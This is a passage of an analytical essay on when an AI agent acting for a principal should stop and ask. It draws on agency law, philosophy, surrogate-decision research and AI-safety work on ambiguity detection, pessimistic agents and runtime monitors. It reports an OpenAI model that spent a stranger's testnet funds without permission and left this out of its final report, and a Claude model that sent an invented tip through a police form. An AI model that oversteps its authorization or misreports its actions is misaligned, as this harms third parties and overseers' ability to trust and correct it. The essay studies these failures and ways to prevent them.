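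The other incident is more like the varnish invoice. Evaluators had the same model make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, including a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. The model used the page's form to send an invented tip. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area" (quoted in Ghaffary, *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*), although the page described no suspect. A spam filter caught the message.

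Search Engine Journal reports that the instructions covered some risks of having a model use random web pages, ruling out logging in and sharing personal information, but did not mention submitting forms. Anthropic judged from the transcript that Claude seemed to be producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, though it said further analysis might change its view. This is better evidence of an act that looked ordinary to the model than anything in the practice-form case, because the model apparently treated a message to homicide detectives as sample text.

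Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it is confident in its safeguards. It also added automatic detection of such actions, which blocked all the described incidents in testing, according to the Russian account. These checks detect kinds of action, so they could stop a real form from being submitted however familiar the page looks. But Anthropic tested them on incidents it already knew about, so the result is little evidence that they would catch a kind of action nobody there has thought of yet.

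## Asking whether the principal would still consent

Anthropic's new checks look for particular kinds of action, so they can only catch kinds that somebody has already thought of. An agent also needs a way to handle surprises that nobody listed, most of which are harmless. In the year after the owner let her agent pay invoices of up to 5,000 euros, the varnish supplier changed its logo, the electricity company added a line for a new levy, and the upholstery mill moved its billing to an online portal. She foresaw none of these changes, but she would have written the same grant if she had, whereas foreseeing the split order for oak would have led her to write a narrower one.

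### Broken assumptions

The oak exposed a broken assumption, which is an assumption behind a grant that proves false, where the principal would have limited the grant had she known. She may have stated the assumption, or it may be tacit. Let *G* be the set of actions that her grant lets the agent take without asking, and let *H* be the set she would have allowed if she had known that a certain assumption would prove false. The assumption is broken if it is false and

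$$G \setminus H \neq \varnothing$$

In words, *G* contains at least one action that she would have withheld. The owner probably assumed that her suppliers would keep sending invoices by email. The mill's portal made that false, but *H* is still the same set as *G*, so the agent can carry on. She also assumed that one invoice meant one purchase. In this case, the six timber payments are in *G* but not in *H*, while the electricity bill is in both, so the agent may keep paying it.

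Whether a situation breaks one of the owner's assumptions is a separate question from whether it is unfamiliar to the model or whether she foresaw it. The hinge-maker's home-made file was unfamiliar to the model but broke no assumption, while the varnish invoice that would have breached the loan condition looked ordinary and broke one. The portal was unforeseen and broke none. An event she foresaw can also break an assumption. Suppose that when she wrote the grant, she told the agent that her insurer covered losses from forged invoices. She knew that the policy would expire in June and considered the chance that she might forget to renew it, but dismissed it as too small to matter. In June she forgot. She had thought of this possibility, but if she had known that it would happen, she would have set the limit at a few hundred euros.

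The agent cannot look up *H*, because the owner never wrote it down. It can only apply the consent test, which long predates software, and ask whether she would still agree to this payment if she knew the present facts.

### Aristotle's absent legislator

In Book V, chapter 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle asks how equity can be just although it departs from the law. He answers that laws have to be general, but on some matters no general statement is right in every case. The legislator writes for the usual case, knowing that the rule will sometimes be wrong. Aristotle blames neither the law nor the legislator, because the error comes from the nature of practical affairs. When the rule does not fit a case, it is right to correct the omission by saying, in W. D. Ross's translation, "what the legislator himself would have said had he been present", and what he would have put into his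 law if he had known. Aristotle compares this correction to the lead ruler that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to the shape of the stone.

His formula contains two questions, and the oak purchase shows that they can have different answers. Suppose the workshop manager got the timber for a third less than the usual price. If the owner were present when the invoices arrived, she might well say that the company should buy it. But if she had known about split orders when she wrote the grant, she would have required the agent to ask her about any purchase above 5,000 euros, however good the price, because she wanted to see large sums before they left the account. An agent that considers only whether she would like the purchase will pay the invoices and defeat the purpose of her limit.

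The consent test therefore has to cover how the agent acts as well as what it does. The agent should ask whether the principal would agree to its paying for the oak without consulting her, as well as whether she would agree to the purchase. For most payments the two questions have the same answer. The answers differ when she cares about deciding for herself, which is often why she set a limit.

### The wording of agency law

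Under American agency law, an agent's authority depends on nearly this question. According to section 2.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of current common law rules, an agent has actual authority if, when it acts, it reasonably believes, in accordance with what the principal has conveyed to it, that she wishes it to act that way. What she conveyed when she granted the authority is evidence of her wishes, but the agent has to judge whether she still has them when it acts.

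Section 2.02, which Open Casebook's teaching materials *Agency* quote in full, deals with interpretation. It covers whatever the principal's words and conduct designate or imply, together with acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Someone hired to drive a parcel across the country may buy petrol on the principal's account, but not a games console. If the agent knows what the principal meant by her words, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the agent must read them as a reasonable person in its position would, given the context, the circumstances it has notice of and its duty of loyalty to her.

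Suppose a human bookkeeper held the owner's grant. If he knew that by "invoice" she meant "purchase", he could not use her wording to justify paying for the oak. If he didn't know, he would still see six invoices for one delivery and a limit with an obvious purpose. A loyal bookkeeper would suspect that she cared about the 29,400 euros and would ask her.

Open Casebook also includes an exercise, taken from the Restatement's illustrations, in which a routine act has an unusual consequence, as with the varnish invoice. Pat, a photographer, authorizes a business manager, Anne, to endorse and deposit the cheques that publishers send. From what Pat has told her, Anne believes that she may not bind Pat to anything else. A line printed on the back of one magazine's cheque turns an endorsement into a release of all claims against the magazine. Open Casebook leaves students to decide whether Anne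 may release the claims. Under the wording of section 2.02, she seems to have no authority to do so, because she knows the limit that Pat had in mind, even though Pat hired her to endorse cheques.

Authority that began validly can also end. Under section 3.09 of the Restatement, it terminates by agreement, or once events ought to convince a reasonable agent that the principal "no longer would assent to the agent's taking action" for her. This is the consent test written as a Restatement rule. It concerns whether she would assent to the agent acting, so it covers the oak even at a bargain price. It does not mention unusual inputs or failures of foresight, so the owner's lapsed insurance would count even though she had considered the risk, provided that the agent learned of the lapse.

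The proviso matters because section 3.09 depends on what an agent should conclude. An inattentive bookkeeper loses his authority if a reasonable one would have seen the problem, but only if the circumstances give him some basis for seeing it. If he has never seen the loan contract and nobody has told him about it, the varnish invoice gives him no reason to suspect a problem. He still has authority to pay it on 31 March, even though the assumption behind the grant is broken. Several neighbouring rules also protect an agent who could not have known. For example, the principal's revocation or death ends the agent's authority only when the agent has notice of it.

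Whether an assumption has broken thus depends on the principal and the world, but the end of the agent's authority also depends partly on the agent's evidence. If that evidence is in the agent's files, the agent should notice it. Otherwise the principal would have to supply it, and she is unlikely to do so for an assumption she has never examined.

### What a question has to contain

Section 8.06 of the Restatement sets conditions for an agent asking its principal to consent to something that would otherwise breach its duty of loyalty, such as buying from a company the agent owns. The agent must act in good faith and disclose every material fact that it knows or should know would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. The principal can also consent in advance, but only to a specific transaction or to transactions of a specified type that could reasonably be expected in the ordinary course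 of the relationship.

The rule covers conflicts of interest, but it is a sensible standard for everyday payments too. A question about the caterer's second bill that mentioned the odd handwriting but not the bailiff would not meet it. Neither would asking six times in a week whether to pay "a timber invoice for 4,900 euros", because she would approve all six payments without learning about the oak.

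Section 8.06 also excuses the agent from disclosing facts if the principal has indicated that she already knows them or does not wish to know them. This applies to the competitor who had arranged for her bank to top up the account. If she has told her agent about the arrangement, it doesn't need to raise the subject every March.

### Emergencies that enlarge authority

So far the consent test has only reduced the agent's authority, but agency law also lets unforeseen events expand it. Section 47 of the second Restatement (1958) applies when an unforeseen situation arises that the terms of the authorization don't cover and the agent cannot practicably communicate with the principal. Unless they have agreed otherwise, the agent may then do what it reasonably believes necessary to prevent substantial loss to her in the matters she has entrusted to it.

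The textbook chapter *Liability of Principal and Agent; Termination of Agency* gives the same rule and contrasts it with ordinary implied authority. A hotel manager may order more stationery from a printer, but he may not rename the hotel or commission a new logo. But in an emergency, he may take steps that would normally need the owner's specific permission.

The rule in the Montana Code Annotated's *When agent may disobey instructions* (2013) goes further because it does not require an unforeseen event. It gives an agent the power to disobey instructions if this is clearly in the principal's interest and there is too little time to communicate with her. A Montana agent could therefore rely on it even if the principal had foreseen the situation and given the wrong instruction. Montana adopted the rule in 1895, and it has counterparts in California's civil code and the nineteenth-century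 Field code.

English law has a similar doctrine, agency of necessity, which *Authority and Necessity in the Law of Agency* describes as fragmented. It covers commercial agents with formal contracts as well as cases like Roman law's *negotiorum gestio*, in which a stranger looks after somebody's affairs without any consent. These cases are loosely connected by a set of practical conditions, including a real necessity and no practical way to reach the principal. Courts have taken the second condition seriously. In Springer v. Great Western Railway (1921), a railway company sold a load of tomatoes locally because bad weather and a strike had delayed them and they were spoiling. The company lost because it could have asked the owner first.

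These rules developed when a letter might take weeks to arrive. A software agent can usually message its principal within seconds, so it will seldom have the excuse that it could not ask, although she may be unable to reply if she is asleep or on a plane.

### The babysitter and the amusement park

Parents also give open-ended grants of authority. In Biden v. Nebraska (2023), the US Supreme Court held that Congress had not empowered the secretary of education to cancel roughly 430 billion dollars of student debt under a law that let him waive or modify student aid rules in a national emergency. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed, and wrote separately to explain why courts expect a clear statement from Congress before they accept that it has handed over so large a power.

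Barrett's example is a parent who hires a babysitter for a weekend, hands over a credit card and says, "Make sure the kids have fun." The babysitter takes the children on a road trip to an amusement park, where they spend two days on rollercoasters and a night in a hotel. Barrett grants that this may follow the instruction literally, but highly doubts that it follows a reasonable understanding of it. She thinks permission to spend money on fun would normally cover a local ice cream parlour or cinema, and that a parent willing to approve such a big trip would have said so more clearly.

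Barrett adds that context could change her answer. The parent might have left amusement park tickets on the counter or said that she had budgeted $2,000 for the weekend. The babysitter might have taken the children on such trips before, or might be their grandmother. As in section 2.02, the scope of the permission depends on both the words and what the agent knows about the person who said them.

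The legal scholars Kevin Tobia, Brian Slocum and Daniel Walters tested the example on ordinary Americans in *Major Questions, Common Sense?* (2024). Participants read the parent's instruction and judged whether the babysitter had violated it. The babysitter's use of the credit card varied, from buying everyday treats to visiting the amusement park to hiring an entertainer who brings a live alligator to the house. Contrary to Barrett's expectation, a large majority thought the amusement park trip did not violate the instruction.

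This is good evidence against a claim about how people read instructions, and it should make an agent's designer less confident that she can guess where ordinary people draw the line. It is weaker evidence about consent. Someone may think that the babysitter obeyed the instruction but should have called before booking a hotel, and a parent may feel this more strongly than a stranger reading about it in a survey. Section 3.09 concerns what this parent would assent to, and the most common reading of her instruction is only a starting point for deciding that.

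Barrett's example also contains no broken assumption, since nothing changes between the instruction and the trip. The dispute is over how much the instruction covered from the beginning. An assumption would break if the parent had left tickets on the counter and the radio reported on Saturday morning that a rollercoaster at the park had derailed overnight. The parent had clearly authorized the trip by leaving the tickets, but the babysitter should now conclude that she would no longer consent to it.

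The Supreme Court considered large delegations again in February 2026, when it held in Learning Resources v. Trump that a law on economic emergencies did not authorize the president to impose tariffs. Barrett and Justice Neil Gorsuch, both in the majority, disagreed in separate opinions about where the requirement for clear authorization comes from. Barrett treats it as part of reading a text in context, whereas Gorsuch grounds it in the constitution's division of powers. Designers of agents face a comparable choice about why an agent should hold back from a very large step. It might infer that its principal did not mean to permit the step, or it might follow a fixed rule that requires express permission for large steps whatever she meant. An agent that relies on inference can adapt to the grandmother and the tickets, but a fixed rule still works when the agent infers badly.

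### From human agents to software

Several legal scholars have asked how much of this applies to AI. Riedl and Desai, in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), compare implied authority with what computer scientists call under-specification, the problem that nobody can list everything an agent should and should not do. In their example, an agent is told to send a document overnight for at most $100, to arrive by 10 a.m. If it chooses a $95 courier over the $75 postal service because the post has been unreliable, it has probably acted reasonably. A human agent who spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50 himself.

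They also discuss a case where the facts behind an errand change. A user sends an agent to buy groceries, including eggs, with the implied aim of getting the best price. If bird flu has just broken out, the agent must weigh paying much more against going without a staple food. They cite a real case in which a shopping agent spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs, including taxes and fees. Whether that was a mistake depends on the user. Someone baking for a wedding that afternoon might be grateful, while someone who wanted an omelette probably assumed the eggs would cost a few dollars and would rather have been asked.

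Unlike the courier's customer, the user of an AI agent cannot recover the 50 dollars from the agent. The threat of liability makes human agents careful not to decide too readily that the principal would not mind. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, conclude that agency law should not apply directly to AI agents. They instead use it to specify harms to avoid and goals to meet, and look for engineering that achieves the same results. One of their main tools is the API, the interface through which a program sends requests to another company's system, because it can restrict what an agent can do. A bank's interface could refuse any payment that takes the owner's account below 250,000 euros. But someone would have to think of that condition and enter it, so this protects the owner only against assumptions that she or the bank has already examined.

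*Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper submitted to a 2026 machine learning conference, is more sceptical about the comparison. It points out that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot form agreements, hold property or feel the threat of a lawsuit, and argues that the company providing the system is the only plausible legal agent. It also describes the many parties that shape what an AI agent does. A company trains the model, another may host it and set its general instructions, a developer adds prompts and tools, and then the user makes a request. When instructions conflict, the developer's usually override the user's for safety and security.

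This makes it less clear whose consent the test concerns. For the varnish invoice it is the owner's, because the money and the grant are hers. But suppose the payment company forbids transfers to certain countries. The owner's willingness to make one does not give the agent permission, because she can't lift the company's limit. Each party's consent counts only for the limits that party set, so the agent has to ask whether each party whose limit is at stake would consent.

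### What developers tell their models

AI developers have written versions of the consent test into their guidance. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing the character and conduct it wants from its Claude models. The constitution says that some apparent conflicts arise because an operator, meaning a business that builds a product on Claude, gave ambiguous instructions or failed to anticipate a situation. It says Claude should then consider what the operator would most plausibly want. In one example, an operator has told Claude to respond only in formal English, and a user writes in French. The operator may have cared about formality and not thought of French speakers, or may have wanted English whatever the user's language. If the context doesn't settle it, Claude might answer formally in both languages.

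That answer satisfies both readings, which is easy to do in a paragraph of text. A payment agent rarely has this option, because it cannot both pay an invoice and hold it.

For more consequential actions, the constitution uses the test as a limit. The behaviours Anthropic groups under safety include avoiding high-stakes autonomous actions that Claude's principals have prohibited "or would prohibit if asked". Anthropic also asks Claude to be especially careful before concluding that a safeguard or boundary does not apply to a case. On long tasks, Claude should look for ways to keep working without constant approval, such as making its choices reversible, but a pause is generally most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action.

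OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, under which models should consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its literal wording. Since September 2025 it has also had a section on agents that work for long periods. These agents should work within an agreed scope of autonomy, which covers the goals they may pursue, the side effects that are acceptable, and the points at which they must pause for approval. An agent that believes the scope needs to change should stop and request approval, not enlarge it by itself.

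Both companies therefore rely on inference about what the principal wants, and are warier when the inference would remove a limit. The Model Spec relies mainly on agreement in advance, which works well for the things the user and the agent think to discuss. Anthropic's phrase about what principals would prohibit if asked can also apply to actions nobody has discussed. Neither document is evidence of how often the models behave this way.

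### Hypothetical consent is not consent

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin made an objection in the 1970s that seems to undermine this whole approach. John Rawls had defended principles of justice on the ground that people would agree to them in a fair situation where none of them knew their own position. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. In his example, a man who does not know the value of his painting would have sold it for 100 dollars on Monday. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. It would be unfair to make him sell it for 100 dollars on Wednesday merely because he would have accepted the offer on Monday.

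In the owner's case, the objection is that she consented only to what she actually agreed to. The agent's belief that she would have agreed to pay for the oak does not bind her, and its belief that she would object to a payment under 5,000 euros does not cancel her agreement to such payments.

The first half of this is right. It counts against an agent that acts on consent nobody gave, and against any provider who defends a bad payment by arguing that the owner would have approved it. The second half is less convincing. An agent that holds the varnish invoice does not treat the owner's imagined refusal as a real one, because it asks her and she decides. It also uses the hypothetical question to interpret consent she did give, much as the man who said "teach the children a game" could truthfully say he didn't mean gambling. Dworkin's painting supports this use of the test. The seller's willingness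 on Monday rested on an assumption about the painting's value, and once that assumption fails we no longer want to hold him to it. The consent test depends on what he would agree to on Wednesday, when he knows the facts.

However, holding a payment can also harm the owner. Suppose she has won a used planing machine at an auction, and the seller will offer it to the next bidder unless the money arrives by five o'clock. Something about the invoice makes the agent doubt that she would still agree to pay, and she doesn't answer her phone. If the agent waits, she may lose a machine she wanted because of an objection it only predicted. The agent has to ask whether she would agree to its waiting as well as to its paying. In a case like this, her actual instruction should carry more weight than an uncertain guess about what she would want.

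### How well people predict each other

Medical researchers have tested such guesses for decades, because relatives often have to say what a patient would choose when she cannot speak for herself. In 2006, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The patients answered questions about hypothetical illnesses and treatments, and the surrogates tried to predict their answers. The surrogates were right 68 percent of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them, or when the two had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand.

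An earlier randomized trial by Ditto and colleagues, with 401 elderly outpatients, found much the same. Some patients wrote down their wishes for the surrogate, and some also discussed them, but neither significantly improved the surrogates' predictions. If the finding carries over to agents, giving them a longer list of instructions may help less than one would expect. In 2007 Shalowitz and colleagues reported that a simple rule based on what most people want in given circumstances predicted patients' choices about as well as their relatives did. In 2024 Earp and colleagues proposed, but had not yet tested, training a language model on a patient's own writings and past decisions to predict what she in particular would choose.

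Spouses and children get a third of these questions wrong, and an AI agent with a few months of invoices may not do better. But the medical questions are unusually hard, because people disagree deeply about whether they would want a feeding tube, and some change their minds. By contrast, hardly any borrower wants the bank to recall a loan, and when preferences are that uniform, general knowledge about people will usually be enough.

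A doctor consults the relatives because the patient cannot answer, but the owner can, so the agent only has to predict well enough to know when to ask her. If it wrongly predicts that she would object, she spends a minute answering. If it wrongly predicts that she would agree, she is in the same position as she would have been without the test.

### A test that only narrows

The last sentence holds only if the agent uses the test on payments that it already has permission to make. Otherwise, an agent could use the same reasoning to justify exceeding its limit. For example, the varnish supplier might offer 10% off if the company pays 6,200 euros now for the whole year. That is over the limit, but the agent predicts that the owner would be delighted, so it pays. A fraudster might also write on an invoice that the owner is certain to approve an early payment, and give the agent plausible reasons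 for thinking so. Every limit the owner sets becomes open to argument if the agent may cross it whenever it predicts that she would not mind.

A model that keeps working towards an unfinished task may too readily predict that its principal would want it finished. Anthropic described this kind of persistence in its report on unintended actions.

One remedy is to let the test remove permissions but never add any. Let *R* be the set of actions that the agent predicts she would not want it to take without asking, and let *W* be the set of actions outside her grant that it predicts she would welcome. An agent that uses the test only to narrow acts alone on the set

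$$A = G \setminus R$$

while an agent that uses it in both directions acts alone on

$$A' = (G \setminus R) \cup W$$

The narrowing agent never leaves *G*, however bad its predictions are, but every mistake in *W* is an action the principal had not authorized.

Using predictions of the owner's answer can reduce unwanted actions inside her grant but increase them outside it, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the agent predicts her answer correctly 68 percent of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no. Among 100 doubtful payments inside her grant, she would want to stop 20. Without the test, the agent makes all 20. With it, the agent holds about 14 of them and makes about 6, but it also asks her about 26 payments she would have approved. Suppose she would also refuse 20 of 100 actions outside her grant. An agent that keeps to its grant asks about all 100 and takes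 none of the 20 by itself. If it uses its predictions to decide which to take without asking, it asks her about 61 fewer questions but takes about 6 actions she would have refused.

An owner who valued her time highly enough might accept those 6. She could then widen the grant, which leaves the decision with her.

Aristotle's account of equity similarly favors restraint. He describes the equitable person as someone who takes less than his share even though the letter of the law is on his side. The agent that holds the varnish invoice gives up some of what the wording of its grant allows.

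Agency law gives human agents more latitude. They may take incidental steps that nobody mentioned and may exceed their instructions in an emergency. A rule against all inference in favour of acting would be unworkable for software too. The owner never told her agent that it may log in to the bank's website, and it could not pay anything without doing so. The rule has to separate what her words reasonably include, given what she has conveyed, from what she would have added if somebody had raised it. The first fixes *G* in the way section 2.02 describes, and the narrowing agent does not act on the second. Logging in falls under the first and the year's supply of varnish under the second. Some cases fall in between, as when the babysitter can learn something about what the parent's words meant from the tickets on Barrett's kitchen counter, although the parent never mentioned the tickets.

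The restriction can also harm the principal when she is out of reach. Suppose that on the evening of 31 March a customer's late payment has left the owner's account at 249,000 euros. She is on a flight until morning. The agent can see her savings account and move money out of it, but her grant covers only invoices. A human bookkeeper might reasonably transfer 1,000 euros and explain the next day, and the emergency rule would probably protect him. An agent that can only narrow its grant would message her and leave the account below the bank's minimum overnight, putting a 3 million euro loan at risk. She could prevent this by adding such transfers to the grant, if she thought of it.

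## Which signal should make an agent stop

An agent that applied the consent test to every invoice would have to work out the owner's reasons each time, even for the electricity bill. Most designers would prefer a simpler signal for when to stop and ask. The agent could stop when an input is unfamiliar to the model, when its principal never considered the situation, when an assumption behind the grant is broken, when the possible harm is large, or when the action is missing from a list of permitted ones. These signals often disagree, and each fails on at least one of the furniture company's payments.

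### Ambiguous examples

Models tend to make more mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, and a program can measure unfamiliarity without knowing anything about the principal. AI safety researchers took up a version of this argument early. In a 2016 research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, Taylor et al. included "inductive ambiguity identification" as one of eight topics. They asked how to train a system to detect cases that its training data leave highly undetermined, and to notify people of them. MIRI gave the example of a classifier that separates pictures with cats from pictures without them, which should label a doubtful picture "ambiguous" instead of guessing.

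Researchers often tell a story about a network trained to recognize tanks from photographs in which every tank stood under a cloudy sky. A photograph of a tank in sunshine is ambiguous because the training data fit "tank" and "cloudy" equally well. A person in the network's place could ask the trainers which they meant.

Taylor et al. wanted guarantees as strict as "zero significant mistakes" after a certain period. They cited as a precedent KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, which Li, Littman and Walsh introduced in 2008. A KWIK learner must either answer accurately or say that it doesn't know, and it may say so only a limited number of times. In the simplest version, the learner keeps a list of hypotheses and answers only if they all agree. Otherwise, it asks for the right answer and removes the hypotheses that got it wrong. Each question removes at least one hypothesis, so if one of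 the *n* hypotheses is true, the learner asks at most *n* − 1 questions.

Suppose the owner's agent considers three readings of her 5,000-euro limit: it applies to each invoice, to each purchase, or to everything one supplier bills in a month. They agree about most invoices but not about the oak, which the agent may pay for under the first reading but must ask about under the other two. So it asks her, even though the timber invoices were not unusual for the model. After at most two such questions, it knows which reading is right. But all three readings let it pay the 4,200-euro varnish invoice on 31 March, because none of them includes the bank's minimum balance. The guarantee fails when the right reading is not on the list, a weakness it shares with Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' method.

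### Leaving the first time to a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, replace the short list with an enormous one. Their idealized agent keeps a vast collection of world models, each of which predicts what will follow from any action, and weights them by how well they have predicted events so far. It takes the models with the largest weights until these add up to more than β, a number just below 1 that the designer chooses. Let 𝓜^β be this set. The agent then follows the policy π (a rule for choosing actions) that has the best worst case across the set:

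$$\pi^{\beta} = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^{\beta}} V_{\nu}^{\pi}$$

Here *V* is the future reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, that the policy would earn if the world model ν were true. A higher β admits less likely models and makes the agent more pessimistic.

At each step the agent may let a mentor, who could be a human, choose the action. To decide whether to defer, it samples one world model and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to its beliefs, and calculates the value the mentor would achieve under those models. It defers if that value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

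Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent will probably not be the one to make something happen for the first time. Let *E* be an event that has never happened in the agent's history, such as a payment that takes the company's account below 250,000 euros. The probability that the agent never causes the first occurrence by its own choice is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

where *w*(μ_E) is the weight that the agent gives at the start to one particular world model, μ_E. This model matches the real world until *E* happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Before *E* happens, no observation can count against μ_E more than against the truth, because the two make the same predictions. If β is close enough to 1, μ_E stays in the set, and any policy that causes *E* at that step has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore does something else or, if every option is worth zero,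 defers to its mentor. The guarantee is only a probable one because misleading observations can lower the weight of the truth itself, and of μ_E along with it.

If the agent starts by giving μ_E a weight of 1 in 10,000, the probability is at least 99 percent when β = 0.999999. When β = 0.999, the formula gives a negative lower bound, so it guarantees nothing.

The theorem requires the real world to be among the agent's models, which must include every world model that a computer could run within certain limits on time and memory. A program must also be able to recognize *E* from the agent's record of actions and observations, within a slightly tighter time limit, or else μ_E might be missing from the collection. The agent's actual rewards must stay above some positive minimum. But nobody has to write the program that recognizes *E*, or even know what *E* is, so the result covers events that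 the designers never thought of. Nobody can run such an agent unless its collection of models is very simple, and Cohen and Hutter offer it as an ideal for practical methods to approximate.

If the owner's agent could work this way, it might well catch the varnish invoice. The payment would take the account below 250,000 euros for the first time in the agent's experience, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would leave it to the owner even if it had never seen the loan contract. However, the account had already fallen from more than 600,000 euros, and the agent would have had the same reason to stop at every new low, including 400,000 and 300,000. Every payment is unprecedented under some description, and β affects how many of those descriptions the agent takes seriously.

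"Unprecedented" here refers to the agent's own history, not to the model's training data or the owner's foresight. If the owner once approves a split order, perhaps without noticing that it is split, split orders have a precedent, and the theorem does not rule out the agent paying the next one by itself. Cohen and Hutter therefore claim protection from a catastrophe only if the mentor can be trusted not to cause it. They also prove that the agent's requests become rarer over time and that in the long run it does at least as well as its mentor.

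One corollary comes close to the consent test. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take an action that its mentor would certainly never take, if a program can recognize such actions within the same limits. But the owner might have paid a timber invoice for 4,900 euros herself in a busy week, so the corollary would not protect her from the oak purchase.

### Judging a monitor by the mistakes it catches

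Engineers who build working systems use much simpler detectors, and they disagree about how to tell a good one from a bad one. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, discuss monitors, which are programs that watch a neural network and discard its unsafe outputs. They argue that researchers should judge a monitor by the wrong predictions it discards. Let *f* be the network and Ω(*x*) the right answer for the input *x*. The scope of the model is the set of inputs that it gets right:

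$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

A perfect monitor accepts everything inside this set and rejects everything outside it. Whether an input resembles the training data makes no difference.

Guérin and colleagues tested how well a detector of unfamiliar inputs can identify a network's errors. They paired each of three image collections with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Some sets showed new categories, some contained blurred, brightened or pixelated versions of the original pictures, and some contained pictures that an attacker had altered to fool the network. Because the researchers knew which images were unfamiliar, they could simulate a perfect detector of unfamiliar images. With new categories, this detector still missed more than 7 percent of the networks' errors in most experiments, because networks also misclassify familiar pictures. With altered pictures, it missed a larger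 share and also discarded many correct predictions. For example, moderate brightening lowered one network's accuracy from about 94 to 80 percent, so rejecting every brightened picture would discard about four correct predictions for each wrong one.

The choice of standard also affected which of six real monitors performed best. Even training examples can lie outside a model's scope, since one network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. When Guérin and colleagues removed such images before fitting one of the monitors, the share of errors it caught rose from 75 to 77 percent, with almost no loss of precision. The gain was small but consistent across their tests.

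*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set a monitor's threshold, also adopts the standard, partly because it removes the need to define "out-of-distribution". Two papers on aircraft that land by camera take similar positions. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) treats unfamiliarity as a rough proxy for errors at best. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking whether the network's internal representation contains the features that its prediction normally relies on. An image can look valid and produce a confident answer even when those features are missing.

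An agent that pays invoices can be wrong about the invoice or about what the owner wants. A monitor for reading errors could catch the caterer's 310 euros if the agent had read it as 3,100, but it would have no error to catch in the oak case, since the agent read all six invoices correctly. If we widened the standard by letting Ω(*x*) be the action the owner would want, the oak payments would be errors. But the right answer would then depend on her as well as on the invoice, and it would differ for the competitor who had made an arrangement with her bank. Guérin and colleagues recommend their standard partly because researchers have labelled data and can easily measure a monitor's performance, but nobody has labels for what an owner would have wanted, except where she has already answered.

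### Situations the principal never considered

An agent could instead stop whenever its principal had not considered the situation. The argument is that a permission records a decision, and a principal has not decided about a case she never considered. The court in the Spalding case reasoned similarly when it asked what the parties had actually considered about the fire. The Restatement's rule on advance consent to conflicts of interest likewise requires the principal to have specified at least the type of transaction.

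The upholstery mill's new billing portal is a counterexample to the rule that an agent should stop whenever it meets something the owner didn't foresee. Harmless changes like this happen all year, and an agent that asked about each one would soon lose the owner's attention. The signal also misses some cases that matter. The owner had considered that she might forget to renew her insurance against forged invoices, so an agent that relied on this signal would have kept paying after the policy lapsed.

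The agent can't observe the signal directly either, since the owner can't list what she has overlooked. It could treat everything missing from her written records as unconsidered, but those records are mostly a one-line grant.

### Harm, and a case where there was almost none

An agent can apply a limit on harm without knowing what the owner was thinking. Shavit and colleagues favour this approach when they reserve human approval for actions too important to get wrong, and the owner used it when she set her limit at 5,000 euros. Maskin and Tirole's argument that people can plan for payoffs without foreseeing their causes would support it too. The limit also directs her attention to the payments where a mistake would cost the most.

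But a limit covers only the kinds of loss that someone thought to measure. Hers measures the amount on each invoice. By that measure, the varnish payment put 4,200 euros at risk, although it would have let the bank demand 3 million. She could also measure the account balance, but only if she thought of the loan. Some losses don't involve money at all, such as those the principals suffered from the invented tip to the Philadelphia police and the indignant post about the software maintainer.

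A case that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 illustrates the trouble with letting an agent estimate every kind of harm for itself, without a fixed measure. According to The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026), OpenAI had asked an internal model from its GPT-5.6 Sol family to update a cryptocurrency trading prototype. The task included publishing code on a test network, which costs a fee even though the network's currency has no value outside testing. OpenAI gave the model no funded wallet and no permission to spend from accounts it found by itself, according to Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*. The model found somebody else's account that it could open and paid the fee from there.

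The model had considered whether taking the cryptocurrency was acceptable. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* quotes its reasoning, in which it described the funds as "effectively abandoned" and the currency as valueless. The model did not mention where the money came from in its final report on the task. This happened on 26 June, and OpenAI discovered it on 25 September. The company took the case as evidence that models may substitute their own estimate of the harm for the owner's consent.

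The payment was outside the model's authorization whatever it cost, and a harm limit that worked perfectly would have let it through. The model's estimate of the harm may have been about right, and a defender of harm limits could say that the signal worked, because almost nobody lost anything and a question would have wasted somebody's time. But the account holder never got to decide whether the funds were abandoned, and the model could not learn whether they were from being able to open the account. Because the model told nobody, its estimate also went unchecked for three months.

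### Permission as the default

A list of permitted actions could have stopped that payment, because nothing in the task allowed the model to spend a stranger's funds. The principle comes from computer security. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder call it "fail-safe defaults" and advise designers to make a system refuse whatever nobody has expressly allowed.

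Part of their argument is that designers of a large system will give some things too little thought, and that refusal is the safer default for those. Refusing by default also makes mistakes easier to notice. When a designer leaves a legitimate action off a list of permitted ones, somebody soon complains that she can't do her work, but a dangerous action left off a list of forbidden ones goes unnoticed until somebody takes it.

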